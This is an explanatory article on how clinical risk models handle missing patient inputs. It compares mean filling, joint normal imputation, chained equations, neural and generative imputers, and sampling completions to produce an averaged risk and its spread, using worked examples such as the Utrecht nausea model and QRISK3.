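# Missing Inputs in Medical AI: Imputation by Sampling and the Risk of Overconfident Predictions

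## What happens when a diagnostic model is missing part of a patient's record?

A risk model uses data about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors consult these models when deciding whether to prescribe a preventive drug, order a scan or operate. Each model takes a fixed set of inputs, also called predictors, such as the patient's age, a blood pressure reading or a blood test result. In a clinic, some of these inputs are often missing because nobody ordered the test, the result has not come back, or a nurse entered it in a field the software does not read. The software must then either stop or fill the gap, which is called imputation. How it fills the gap affects both the predicted risk and how much the doctor should trust it.

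*Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Mi, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic models, which concern a condition the patient may already have, from prognostic models, which concern something that may happen later. The British calculator QRISK is a prognostic model that estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Missing inputs cause the same problem in both kinds of model, and several of the best-documented cases involve heart disease.

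### A model small enough to work by hand

Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, published the coefficients of a model that University Medical Center Utrecht used to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. It is a logistic model, and it works in two steps. First, multiply each input by its coefficient and add the products to a constant, which gives a score *s*. Then convert the score into a probability:

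risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives 50%, and the result always stays between 0 and 100%. Here is the sum for an invented patient, a 60-year-old man who does not smoke, will stay in hospital overnight and will breathe an inhaled anesthetic during knee surgery.

| Input | Coefficient | This patient | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.12 | | 0.12 |
| Age, per year | −0.017 | 60 | −1.02 |
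| Female | 0.36 | no | 0 |
| Current smoker | −0.50 | no | 0 |
| Earlier nausea after surgery, or motion sickness | 0.60 | not recorded | 0 or 0.60 |
| Abdominal or middle ear surgery | 0.48 | no | 0 |
| Inhaled anesthetic | 0.35 | yes | 0.35 |
| Day surgery | −1.16 | no | 0 |

If he has no history of nausea or motion sickness, his score is −0.55 and his risk is 37%. If he has such a history, his score is 0.05 and his risk is 51%.

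Doctors can judge such predictions by their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank patients by risk. It is measured by the C-statistic, the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who went on to vomit than to one who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 37 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 37% will vomit. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every risk is double what it should be.

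Anesthetic practice had changed since the Utrecht model was developed, and the hospital now wanted to use the model on day patients too. On local patients, the original version had a C-statistic of 0.62 and a calibration slope of 0.57. The ideal slope is 1. A lower slope means the model is overconfident, with its high predicted risks too high and its low ones too low. After the team re-estimated the coefficients and added an input for day surgery, the C-statistic rose to 0.68 and the slope to 1.00.

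Both measures describe groups of patients, so models that do well on them can still disagree widely about one person's risk. Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, compared six ways of computing a QRISK-style score from English primary care records. Of the women given a risk of 9 to 10% by the simplest version, 95% had risks from 4.4 to 16.3% under the fullest version. Yet the usual discrimination measure was nearly the same for both, at 0.86 for the simplest version and 0.87 for the fullest.

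That range matters because doctors act on a treatment threshold, the risk above which treating is judged better than not treating. For statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, the UK threshold is a ten-year risk of 10%, according to Patient.info's *Cardiovascular risk assessment*. If the Utrecht anesthetist gave an extra anti-nausea drug to patients with a risk above 40% (an invented figure), the one unrecorded answer in the table would determine whether the man of 60 got it.

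### Why the values are not there

Some data are missing because a patient declines to answer a question, or because a test is so expensive that the hospital runs it on only a few people. Mi and colleagues also cite differences in insurance, in access to care and in what individual practitioners enter. Equipment can be unavailable. Very often the information exists but not in a form that software can use. At Utrecht, the type of operation was commonly missing from the nausea model's inputs because surgeons had described it in free text.

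Missing data also occur in the datasets researchers use to build models. Statisticians have worked on that problem for decades, but it differs from the one in the clinic. Mi and colleagues divide a model's life into development, when researchers choose the inputs and fit the formula; validation, when they test it on other patients; and deployment, when it estimates risks for new patients. During development, researchers can drop patients with incomplete records. The usual alternative is multiple imputation, in which they draw several plausible values for each gap, fit the model on each filled-in copy of the dataset and pool the results.

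These methods are hard to apply to a single patient. Dropping the patient means giving no answer. Multiple imputation is unbiased only if the outcome helps to determine the imputed values, so a researcher's estimate of a missing cholesterol reading depends partly on whether that person later had a heart attack. A doctor treating a patient doesn't know the outcome yet and is using the model to predict it. The standard procedure also adds the new patient to the full development dataset and refits everything, which takes time and would require each clinic to store other people's records securely. The doctor may also be unable to ask the patient for the missing information. For example, the Utrecht software calculated risk while the patient was under anesthesia.

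Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* that research on missing data has mostly sought unbiased coefficients. A deployed model, however, has to give accurate, well-calibrated risks for new individuals. Practice does not yet reflect this difference. In *Missing data was handled inconsistently in UK prediction models*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) reviewed 23 models recommended by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England. About half of the development articles did not report how the researchers had handled missing data, and only three models had a consistent approach from development through to use.

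### Three kinds of missingness

Whether a fill is safe depends on why the value is absent, and statisticians sort the reasons into three classes.

Values are missing completely at random when their absence does not depend on any of the data, known or unknown. For example, if a laboratory analyzer breaks down one afternoon, the patients whose blood was in the queue have no result, but they are no sicker or healthier than anyone else.

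Values are missing at random when their absence depends only on things that are known. Suppose a practice measures cholesterol in most patients over 60 and in few under 40, and within each age group the choice to measure does not depend on the cholesterol level. The name misleads many people because these gaps follow a strong pattern. They are random only within an age group, and because age is on file, careful imputation can account for it.

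Values are missing not at random when their absence depends on the unseen value. For example, heavy smokers may leave the smoking question blank out of embarrassment. The recorded answers are then misleading, because people who answered smoke less on average than those who didn't.

The first class is the most convenient but the least common. The checklist for reviewers *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies* warns that data are seldom missing completely at random, so patients with full records differ from patients without them. *Imputation Free Deep Survival Prediction with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* (Hong, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) explains that in electronic records, clinicians order tests in response to symptoms, so people with severe conditions often have fuller records, while groups with poor access to care have sparser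 ones. Inspecting the dataset can't distinguish the second class from the third, because that would require the missing values. The class can also change between stages. For example, a research team may try to get a blood sample from every participant, while the clinic that later adopts the model will not.

### What working tools do with a gap

Software products that run QRISK3, the current version of the calculator, handle missing data differently. According to Skyline's *QRISK3 Calculator*, the documentation for one clinical system, the software gives no score without body mass index, systolic blood pressure and the cholesterol ratio. Full Health Medical's *QRISK3®* page describes another product, which requires only the cholesterol ratio of these three and uses estimated data if the other two are blank. The public QRISK website, which warns health professionals not to use it for direct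 patient care, lets visitors leave all three blank. So a patient who has never been weighed gets no score from the first product but an ordinary-looking percentage from the second.

Returning no score is a cautious and common response. In the 2021 review, 57% of the models required complete data at the point of use. But a doctor without a score has to rely on judgment alone, and this happens most often for patients with incomplete records, who may be the ones with the least access to care.

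Where QRISK3 software does fill gaps, it uses several methods. *Development and validation of a postpartum cardiovascular disease risk prediction model* (2025) lists those that its research team copied from the deployed algorithm. The team replaced missing blood pressure, body mass index and cholesterol ratio with values estimated from age and sex, and missing deprivation scores with the median. It treated patients with no smoking record as non-smokers and those with no recorded ethnicity as white. If the record did not mention a condition such as diabetes, the team assumed the patient did not have it. Other accounts differ in the details. Pate and colleagues, and the study *Determining cardiovascular risk in patients with unattributed chest pain*, describe averages that also take ethnicity into account, and the chest pain team gave patients with no smoking record the most frequent category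 for their age, gender and ethnicity.

Some of these assumptions are much safer than others. A family doctor who has diagnosed diabetes will normally have recorded it, so a missing entry is decent evidence that the patient does not have it, but the same is not true of smoking. In the records that Pate and colleagues analyzed, smoking status was missing for roughly a quarter to a third of patients, and among those with a recorded status, 27% of women and 36% of men were current smokers. If patients without a recorded status smoked at similar rates, assuming they were non-smokers would be wrong for about one in three of them, and each of these errors would make the predicted risk too low.

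The error runs in the same direction when a whole group of inputs is unavailable. QRISK3 added seven inputs to its predecessor QRISK2, including migraine, severe mental illness and steroid prescriptions. The free health checks that the National Health Service (NHS) offers to adults aged 40 to 74 do not collect these inputs, so providers outside general practice may run the model on the older inputs alone. NHS Health Check's *QRISK®3 Explained* (2021) calls the result a "limited" score. It gives the example of a white man of 58 with severe mental illness who takes antipsychotic medication. His score is 9.1% on QRISK2, which does not include his illness, and 10.4% on QRISK3 with the illness included. Other changes between the two versions could account for part of the difference, but the scores fall on either side of the statin threshold. The guidance tells staff to explain to patients that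 their score and treatment might change once the information is in their general practice record, and it says that limited scores could widen health inequalities.

The other common practice is to fill in the population average. The hospital in Utrecht that ran the nausea model also built a dashboard showing heart patients' risk factors, ten-year risk and suggested treatment inside the electronic record. Groenhof, Rittersma and colleagues (2019), in *A computerised decision support system for cardiovascular risk management*, report that two of its risk formulas needed measurements that were missing, a blood marker of inflammation for one and urine protein for the other, so the team entered the mean. When other values were missing, because staff had recorded them in an unexpected part of the record or had not collected them, the dashboard gave no risk estimate or treatment advice. The seven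 physicians who tried it had this problem especially with patients outside the hospital's research cohort, whose risk factors no one had collected in a standard form.

Groenhof and colleagues acknowledge that in the worst case, with no data at all, the dashboard could enter the mean for every input and return the average person's risk. Filling in only some inputs with the mean moves a patient's predicted risk part of the way toward that average. Pate and colleagues call the uncertainty that mean filling adds to an individual's prediction "avoidable" and recommend measuring the missing risk factors. The nausea team at Utrecht used a more refined method, predicting missing inputs from the rest of the patient's record. For example, the surgical service was a good predictor of a missing type of operation, since gynecology patients are more likely than vascular patients to be having abdominal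 surgery. This is a simple case of a learned conditional, a distribution of the missing input given the known ones, estimated from past patients.

### Why the gap disappears from the output

However the software fills the gap, the formula receives an ordinary number. If 30% of past patients had a history of nausea (again an invented figure), mean filling enters 0.3 for the 60-year-old man whose nausea history nobody recorded, although the formula expects 0 or 1. That adds 0.18 to his score, and his risk comes out at 41%.

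A second man is 49 and otherwise like the first, except that his record is complete and shows no history of nausea or motion sickness. His risk is also 41%. The anesthetist sees the same figure for both men and, with a threshold of 40%, gives both the drug.

As a summary of all the men whose history is unknown, 41% is reasonable, because it is close to the average for seven men at 37% and three at 51%. But no complete record could result in a 41% estimate for the first man. Asking one question before the operation would have moved his estimate to 37%, where he does not get the drug, or to 51%, where he clearly does. The second man has no unanswered question that could change his estimate.

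Some tools warn users about missing data. The NHS's *Calculate your heart age* page says that results "may be less accurate" without blood pressure and cholesterol. Groenhof and colleagues wanted the Utrecht dashboard to show doctors which missing values a statistical model had filled in. Such a label would distinguish the two men on the anesthetist's screen, but it wouldn't show whether the missing answer could shift the risk by one percentage point or by fourteen.

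## How does a model learn to fill in values it was not given?

The simplest learned conditional distribution in the Utrecht nausea model could come from a table of past patients showing what share of those under the gynecology service had abdominal surgery. A table works when a record has one missing value and one useful clue, but real records have several missing values in varying combinations. A risk model with ten inputs has 1,023 possible patterns in which at least one input is missing, and each pattern needs its own conditional distributions. No hospital has enough past patients to fill a separate table for every pattern. Practical methods therefore store something more compact and use it to compute the distribution needed for a given patient.

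### Why the fill has to be a random draw

Filling in a missing value with the center of its distribution, the best single guess, hides how uncertain the value is. Stef van Buuren, a statistician at Utrecht University, illustrates this in *3.1 How to generate multiple imputations*, a section of his online textbook, using weekly gas consumption and outdoor temperature at one English house around 1960. If the gas reading for a week at 5°C is missing, a regression line through the other weeks puts it at 4.04 thousand cubic feet. The other weeks scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.86. A random draw adds noise of that size, so it might give 3.2 one time and 4.9 the next. The spread of repeated draws shows how loosely temperature determines gas use. Knowing whether the house had insulation narrows that spread.

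The regression line is estimated from limited data, and data from other winters would have given a slightly different line. A full procedure therefore draws a new slope, intercept and SD each time before it draws the value. Another option, predictive mean matching, finds a few past weeks with similar predictions and copies the actual reading from one of them at random, so the filled-in value is always one that has occurred.

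A clinic's record for a 60-year-old man might be missing his blood pressure. The best guess is the average for men with the same known values, so every such man with a missing reading gets the same number. The completed records then don't show that a few of these men have dangerously high pressure.

Van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values. A good idea?*, measured this loss in simulated data. He deleted half the values of one variable in samples of 1,000, filled them in from two known variables that explained about 20% of its variation, and repeated this 200 times.

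| | Complete data | Best guess | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share of values in the true top tenth | 10.0% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the main known variable | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error of the filled-in values | | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The best guess lost almost half of the extreme values and made the two variables look more closely related than they were. Yet it had half the squared error of the random draw, and machine learning researchers usually rank imputation methods by squared error. The draw's error is twice as large because the hidden value and the draw each differ from the center by a random amount of the same typical size, and the two variances add up. The popular program missForest, which predicts missing values with many decision trees, behaved much like the best guess and kept 5.7% of values in the top tenth. When the known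 variables explained 80% of the variation, little of the spread was lost, with an SD of 1.11 against a true 1.15. So the random draw matters most when the known inputs predict the missing value poorly.

### The joint normal model

Joint normal imputation assumes that patients' inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution. Each input then has a bell-shaped distribution, and any two are related by a straight line plus noise. The model stores the mean and variance of each input and the covariance of each pair, which measures how strongly the two vary together. For ten inputs, that is 65 numbers: ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances.

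With one known and one missing input, the calculation fits on two lines. Measure both inputs in SDs from their means, and call the known value *z* and the correlation between the two inputs *r*. The draws for the missing input then have

center = r × z

SD = √(1 − r²)

If the correlation is 0.75 and the known value is 2 SD above its mean, the draws center on 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, with an SD of √(1 − 0.5625) = 0.66. Without the known value, they would center on 0 with an SD of 1. With a correlation of only 0.25, they would center on 0.5 with an SD of 0.97, barely narrower than without the known value.

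With several known and missing inputs, the same calculation uses matrices. Let μ stand for the means, Σ for the covariances, *m* for the missing inputs and *k* for the known ones:

center = μ_m + Σ_mk Σ_kk⁻¹ (x_k − μ_k)

covariance = Σ_mm − Σ_mk Σ_kk⁻¹ Σ_km

The first formula starts from the means of the missing inputs and adjusts them according to how far each known input lies from its own mean. The inverse, Σ_kk⁻¹, prevents double-counting when known inputs overlap, as weight and waist size do. The second formula subtracts the variation that the known inputs explain from the original variation. The software then draws all the missing inputs together, so that inputs that usually rise together also do so in the completion. The same 65 numbers work for all 1,023 missingness patterns.

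The development data also have gaps, so the means and covariances are hard to estimate directly. The textbook's section *4.4 Joint modeling* describes the usual solution, in which the software starts from rough estimates, draws the missing values, draws new means and covariances based on the completed data, and repeats these two draws many times.

Because the stored model contains no individual records, a clinic can use it without holding other patients' data. *Real-time imputation of missing predictor values in clinical practice* (Nijman, Hoogland and colleagues, 2020) reports that the stored model did better than mean filling for heart patients. It worked best with auxiliary variables, which are facts about the patient that the risk model does not use but that help to predict the missing inputs.

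Inputs often don't follow the bell curve that the method assumes. In *Imputation via Joint Modelling*, Thomas Debray reports that among patients who see their family doctor with a chest infection, C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, has a mean of 53 and an SD of 62. Its correlation with body temperature is 0.25. For a patient with a temperature of 39.1°C, 2 SD above average, the formulas center the draws at 84 with an SD of 60. About 8% of the draws would be below zero, which is impossible. Modelers can reduce this problem by taking logarithms before imputation and converting back afterward.

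Categorical values are harder to fill in. Van Buuren's section *4.6 FCS and JM* uses records of 424 Dutch boys, 180 of whom had no score for stage of puberty, which is numbered 1 to 5. The normal model drew fractional stages and some negative ones. Rounding the draws causes other errors. Suppose 5% of patients have a certain condition, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A normal distribution with the same mean and SD exceeds 0.5 only about 2% of the time, so rounded draws would miss more than half of the cases. Van Buuren advises readers to "impute categorical data by methods for categorical data".

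The model has two further weaknesses. A covariance describes only a straight-line relation, so the model misses curved relations, such as the one between severe infection and white blood cell count, which can be abnormally high or abnormally low. The second formula also leaves out the known values *x_k*, so the width of the draws depends on which inputs are known but not on their values. A patient with very unusual results therefore gets draws as narrow as those of a typical patient.

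### Chained equations

Chained equations, often called MICE after a widely used program, use a separate regression to predict each input from all the others, rather than modeling one overall distribution. The type of regression can match the input, such as linear for blood pressure, logistic for a yes-or-no history, and another type for ordered stages. The stored model consists of the coefficients of all these regressions and, for each numeric input, the size of the scatter around its predicted values.

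Suppose the record of a man like the 60-year-old in the nausea example is missing both his smoking status and his nausea history. In these invented figures, 250 of 1,000 similar past patients smoked, and 45 of the smokers and 225 of the non-smokers had a history of nausea or motion sickness. One regression then gives a smoker an 18% probability of such a history and a non-smoker 30%. The other gives a man with a history a 17% probability of smoking and a man without one 28%.

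Each regression needs the value that the other one supplies, so the software starts by filling in a smoking status at random from past patients, say "smoker". It then draws a history, with an 18% probability of "yes", and gets "no". It redraws smoking status, with a 28% probability of "smoker", and gets "non-smoker", then redraws the history, with a 30% probability of "yes", and gets "yes". After several cycles the starting value no longer matters. The software keeps the current pair as one completion and starts again for the next. Over many completions, about 4.5% will be smokers with a history, as among the 1,000 past patients.

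The section *4.5 Fully conditional specification* in van Buuren's textbook says that five to ten cycles are often enough, because the noise in each draw quickly removes the influence of the starting values. Data with strongly correlated inputs or very incomplete records can need more.

A clinic can reuse regressions fitted once on the development data for each new patient. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of people hospitalized with COVID-19, did this and drew five values for each missing input. Regressions fitted during development often use the outcome as a predictor, but a new patient's outcome is not yet known. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which concerns bloodstream infections from central lines, tested a version that treats the outcome as missing, so the cycle of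 regressions fills in a provisional outcome along with the other missing values.

The main theoretical objection is that the separate regressions may not describe any possible population. In the smoking example they do, because both came from the same table. The odds of a history are 0.51 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers, and the odds of smoking are 0.51 times as high for men with a history as for men without. These two ratios must be equal in any real population. If the smoking regression came from other patients and gave a ratio of 1.5, no group of men could match both regressions. The software would still produce completions, but their proportions would depend on whether it drew smoking or history last.

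Regressions fitted to the same patients can also conflict, because one has a curve or an interaction that the other lacks. The risk is greatest when one input is calculated from others. If the software draws height, weight and body mass index separately, the body mass index will not match the height and weight. The COVID-19 team avoided this by calculating such inputs from their components, which is called passive imputation. In an extreme case from the textbook, one regression gives two inputs a positive relationship and the other gives them a negative one, so the chain swings back and forth without settling.

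Incompatible regressions seem to do little harm in practice. The textbook cites a simulation in which strongly incompatible regressions barely affected the final estimates, and later work found that the order of drawing usually had little effect. Those results are for estimates from whole datasets, however, and a single patient's completions could be further off. If every regression is linear with normally distributed scatter of constant size, the regressions are compatible, because chained equations are then identical to the joint normal model. In the comparisons that van Buuren reviews, the two methods performed about equally well on numeric and yes-or-no inputs, and chained equations did better on inputs with several categories.

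### One network for every missingness pattern

Babylon Health, a London diagnostic software company, had a model with about 1,200 risk factors, diseases and symptoms, nearly all of them unknown for any one patient. It was a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from risk factors to diseases and from diseases to symptoms, with probabilities that medical experts helped to set. The software could easily simulate a complete patient by drawing the risk factors, then the diseases given those risk factors, then the symptoms given those diseases. But working backward from three known symptoms to the probability of everything else was slow. *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models* (Walecki, Buchard and colleagues, 2018) reports that eight graphics processors took five days to get accurate answers for just 200 sets of findings.

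The company's solution was the universal marginaliser, a single neural network that estimates the probability of every finding from any set of known ones. Douglas, Zarov and colleagues (2017), in *A Universal Marginalizer for Amortized Inference in Generative Models*, trained it in four steps:

1. Generate a complete simulated patient from the Bayesian network.
2. Pick a probability between 0 and 1 at random, and hide each finding with that probability.
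3. Give the network two numbers per finding, one for whether it is known and one for its value.
4. Compare the network's probabilities for all the findings with the complete patient, and adjust the network to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is large when the network gave a low probability to what was true.

The penalty is lowest, on average, when the network outputs the true conditional probabilities. After training on enough simulated patients, the network approximates these probabilities closely for most findings, in a single fast pass per patient. The 2018 version trained on 300 billion simulated patients, which took about six days on one processor.

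Each of these probabilities is for a single finding, and drawing the findings separately can produce combinations that no real patient has. Douglas and colleagues give the example of two findings that always occur together, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Separate draws would produce both in one completion in a million instead of one in a thousand, and about one completion in 500 would have one finding without the other.

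The remedy is to draw the missing findings one at a time. After each draw, the software enters the result as if it were known and runs the network again to update the probabilities for the remaining findings. Once the first of the linked findings is drawn as present, the probability of the second rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%. This method requires one run of the network for every missing finding.

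The network also makes errors. In the best version that Douglas and colleagues tested, the average error per finding was about half a percentage point, but the worst error in each case averaged about 30 points. They corrected for this with importance sampling, which weights each completion by its probability under the original Bayesian network divided by its probability under the neural network. Completions that the neural network produces too often then count for less. On an artificial network of 798 findings, Walecki and colleagues found that a million draws guided by the universal marginaliser had an average error of 0.004, against 0.012 for a million ordinary draws. This correction requires the original Bayesian network, which a hospital that trains a similar neural network on its own records does not have. The hospital can also train the network only by hiding values that someone recorded.

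A network trained this way can also contradict itself. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that language models trained to fill in hidden words have this problem because they output far more conditional probabilities than are needed to determine a joint distribution. Similarly, seven numbers determine the joint distribution of three yes-or-no findings, but a universal marginaliser for them outputs 27 conditional probabilities, and nothing forces these to agree. In a toy example from *CONTESTS* (2024), the probability that two answers are both "yes" is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when calculated in one order and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 in the other. Training on samples from one Bayesian network pushes the probabilities toward agreement, so any remaining contradictions come from imperfect training. Because of these contradictions, the order in which missing findings are drawn can affect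 the completions.

How findings are hidden during training also matters. Douglas and colleagues chose a new hiding probability for each patient, so the training records ranged from nearly empty to nearly full. If a coin flip decided whether to hide each of 1,200 findings, about 600 would remain known for nearly every patient. The model would then almost never train on a patient with only five known symptoms, which is what a consultation provides.

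*Masking schemes for universal marginalisers* (Gautam, Lomeli and colleagues, 2020) compared five ways of choosing which findings to hide during training, using an artificial network of 24 findings. Four ignored the medical structure: the coin flip, a random number of known findings, a random probability of leaving each finding known, and a fixed cycle of such probabilities. The fifth left known only findings closely connected to one randomly chosen disease. It was competitive with the others on test cases with the same focus, but when any findings could be known, its errors grew with the number known, because many of those combinations had never appeared in training. The gaps in training should therefore resemble the gaps in use. A network trained on randomly scattered gaps may do badly in a hospital where whole panels of blood tests are missing together.

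The original universal marginaliser handled only yes-or-no findings. Walecki, Gourgoulias and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Marginaliser for Deep Amortised Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, extended it to categories and numbers. For numbers they trained it on squared error, which leads a network to output the average. To sample a blood pressure, the software would also need an estimate of the scatter around that average.

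### Deep generative models

Most newer imputation methods are generative models, neural networks that turn random noise into realistic data. They can capture curved relationships and interactions that a table of covariances misses, and they learn from records without a network built by experts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hossain and Milani, 2025) compares the three main families of these models with chained equations.

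**Variational autoencoders** describe each patient with a few hidden numbers. One network, the encoder, turns the known inputs into a distribution over the hidden numbers, and a second, the decoder, turns hidden numbers back into a distribution over all the inputs. To complete a record, the software draws hidden numbers, runs the decoder on them, and draws the missing inputs from its output. MIWAE, the version in the comparison, can train on incomplete records because it scores the decoder only on values that are present. This relies on the assumption that values are missing at random.

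Adversarial methods train two networks against each other. In GAIN, a generator fills in the missing values and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from recorded ones. The generator learns to make its values harder to distinguish. It also takes random noise as input, and different noise gives different completions. *Imputation Meets Clustering* (2026) describes such methods as fast but prone to unstable training. Adversarial training also does not require the generated values to vary as much as the real ones.

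**Diffusion models** learn to remove noise. During training, the software hides some inputs, adds noise to them in stages and trains a network to predict that noise from the rest of the record. For a new patient, the model fills the gaps with pure noise and removes it a little at a time while the known inputs stay fixed. Starting from different noise gives a different completion. Each patient needs many completions, and each one can take hundreds of steps.

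Hossain and Milani removed 30% of the values from five complete tables of numbers, on subjects such as housing, wine and cancer, and measured the average distance between the true and imputed values in SDs. When the values were missing completely at random, MIWAE was closer than chained equations on four tables, for example 0.57 against 0.78 on the wine table. Chained equations were closer on the fifth, at 0.33 against 0.51. The diffusion model, TabCSDI, had the largest error on all three tables for which they give its results. Its error on the wine table was 1.05, worse than the roughly 0.8 expected from entering the mean every time. It was at a disadvantage there because the table has only 178 rows and the researchers limited its training to save computing time. Hospital datasets can be far larger, but a clinic that collects its own data for a rare disease may have no more rows than that.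 These distances don't measure how well calibrated the draws were, and the methods ranked differently on calibration.

Medical records are difficult for diffusion models because they mix numbers with categories, and gradually adding noise suits numbers best. *Impute-EM* (2026) builds the diffusion process from components designed for each type of data. On mixed tables, this method had the best average rank when other models used the completed data. ForestDiffusion, reviewed in *Missingness-aware Data Imputation via AI-powered Bayesian Generative Modeling* (2026), replaces the neural network with decision trees, which often work well on tables.

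For medical records the gains are less clear. *Learning What Not to Impute* (2026) predicts hospitalization and critical outcomes from records with gaps. For hospitalization, the 2011 decision-tree method missForest did as well as two recent neural networks, the diffusion model DiffPuter and the masked autoencoder CACTI. All three had C-statistics of 0.68 to 0.69 across three levels of missingness, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for filling in the mean or most common value. The paper's own diffusion method, Diff-Joint, scored 0.70 to 0.71. It leaves some values missing because their absence is meaningful, so its lead does not come from better fills alone. The C-statistic reflects only how well the completed records rank patients, so a method can score well while giving one best guess per gap with no variation.

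Masked autoencoders are trained like the universal marginaliser, by hiding values and reconstructing them, but on real data. *Representation Learning of Lab Values via Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) applies them to laboratory results, and *Learning Representations from Incomplete EHR Data with Dual-Masked Autoencoding* (2026) applies them to incomplete health records. *SafeImpute* (2026) lists networks for measurements repeated over a hospital stay, such as GRU-D, BRITS and SAITS, which also use the order of the readings. If a network of this kind is trained only to get as close as possible to each hidden number, it outputs an average and needs an added source of randomness to sample possible completions.

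### Transformers that come already trained

The methods described so far all need training on data from the relevant patients or a model of those patients. TabPFN, a transformer for tables, avoids this because its developers trained it once on millions of artificial datasets. According to *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025), the user then gives it a table of past cases and the new case, and it returns a distribution for the missing entry without retraining. An add-on fills several gaps by going through the columns in turn, much as chained equations do.

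In this case the clinic stores the network and the past patients' records, and it must supply those records with every request. This brings back the data-access problem that the joint normal model solves. The quality of the distributions also depends on the artificial training data. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) points out that the models' calibration holds only for tasks that resemble those data, and that whether lending does needs testing. Whether data from a hospital ward resemble them needs testing too.

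Other transformers train on patient timelines, which list diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and admissions in order of date. They learn to predict the next entry from the earlier ones, as a chatbot's model predicts the next word. To fill a gap, the software can add the code for the missing test to the end of the patient's timeline and sample the result that follows. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* shows that predicting in one direction yields exactly as many conditional probabilities as a joint distribution needs, so these models avoid the contradictions of masked networks. But the model fills a gap in the middle of a timeline using only earlier events, even if a later prescription makes the result obvious. The training timelines also contain only tests that someone ordered. If doctors order a test mainly when they suspect a problem, the sampled result will resemble those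 of patients with a suspected problem, even for someone whose doctor saw no reason to test.

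## How do sampled completions become one prediction and a spread?

Each completion of a patient's record has a value for every input, so the risk model can compute a probability from it as usual. A hundred completions produce a hundred probabilities. Their mean is the averaged prediction, and the spread is how much they differ.

In a hypothetical example, a patient's record lacks the result of a blood test that is either positive or negative. Among past patients with the same known values, 20% tested positive, so the learned conditional distribution gives a positive result a probability of 0.2. The risk model predicts a 60% risk if the test is positive and 5% if negative.

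Now take 1,000 untested patients with her known values. About 200 of them would test positive, and 120 of those have the condition. The other 800 would test negative, and 40 of those have it. That makes 160 in 1,000, so her averaged prediction is 16%:

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

### Why averaging gives the right risk

The same counting works for any number of missing inputs. Let Y = 1 mean that the patient has the condition, and write x_k for the known inputs and x_m for the missing ones. The doctor wants the risk given the known inputs alone:

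P(Y = 1 | x_k) = Σ P(Y = 1 and x_m | x_k)

= Σ P(Y = 1 | x_k, x_m) × P(x_m | x_k)

The sum runs over every set of values that the missing inputs could take. Each patient has one true set, so grouping patients by those values and adding up the groups counts everyone with the condition once. Each group contributes its risk, P(Y = 1 | x_k, x_m), multiplied by its share of the patients, P(x_m | x_k). The risk is the output of the full risk model, and the share is the learned conditional. For numeric inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, call the result the expected prediction, and statisticians call the operation marginalization.

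The equation is exact for true probabilities. Software has only estimates, so the averaged prediction is right only as far as the estimates are.

The risk model must be right for each possible result of the missing test. If 40% of patients with a positive test had the condition, rather than 60%, the correct average would be 12%, and more sampling would not reveal the mistake.

The learned conditionals must also fit the clinic's patients. Khosravi and colleagues construct an example with two yes-or-no inputs and a single logistic formula that is correct in two populations. With both inputs missing, the averaged prediction is 50% in a population where the more important input is "yes" for 55% of people, and 36% in one where it is "yes" for 31%. So a hospital that adopts a published risk formula still needs conditionals estimated from patients like its own.

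The last condition is that a missing test carries no information about the outcome beyond what the known inputs already provide. Suppose doctors skip the test in patients who look well, and only 5% of the untested would test positive. The correct risk for an untested patient is then about 8%, half the averaged prediction. In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) distinguish the risk given the known values from the risk given both the known values and the missingness pattern. Averaging over completions is meant to estimate the first.

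When all these conditions hold, the averaged prediction is the best possible one for every missingness pattern, as Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019) proved in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*. Their proof assumes that the gaps depend only on inputs that are always recorded. Catoire and colleagues tested this result on simulated data with one input missing in up to 70% of cases. The error of the averaged prediction stayed very close to the lowest achievable when the gaps were random or depended only on the recorded input, but not in two of the three scenarios that broke the proof's assumption.

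### The sampling procedure

1. Keep every known input at its recorded value.
2. Draw all the missing inputs together from the learned conditionals, which gives one completion.
3. Run the risk model on the completion and store the probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then report the mean and the SD of the stored probabilities.

For the patient with the missing test, about 20 of 100 completions contain a positive result and give a prediction of 60%, and about 80 contain a negative result and give 5%. The mean of these predictions is close to 16%, and their SD is close to 55 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 22 percentage points. Both get closer to these values with more draws.

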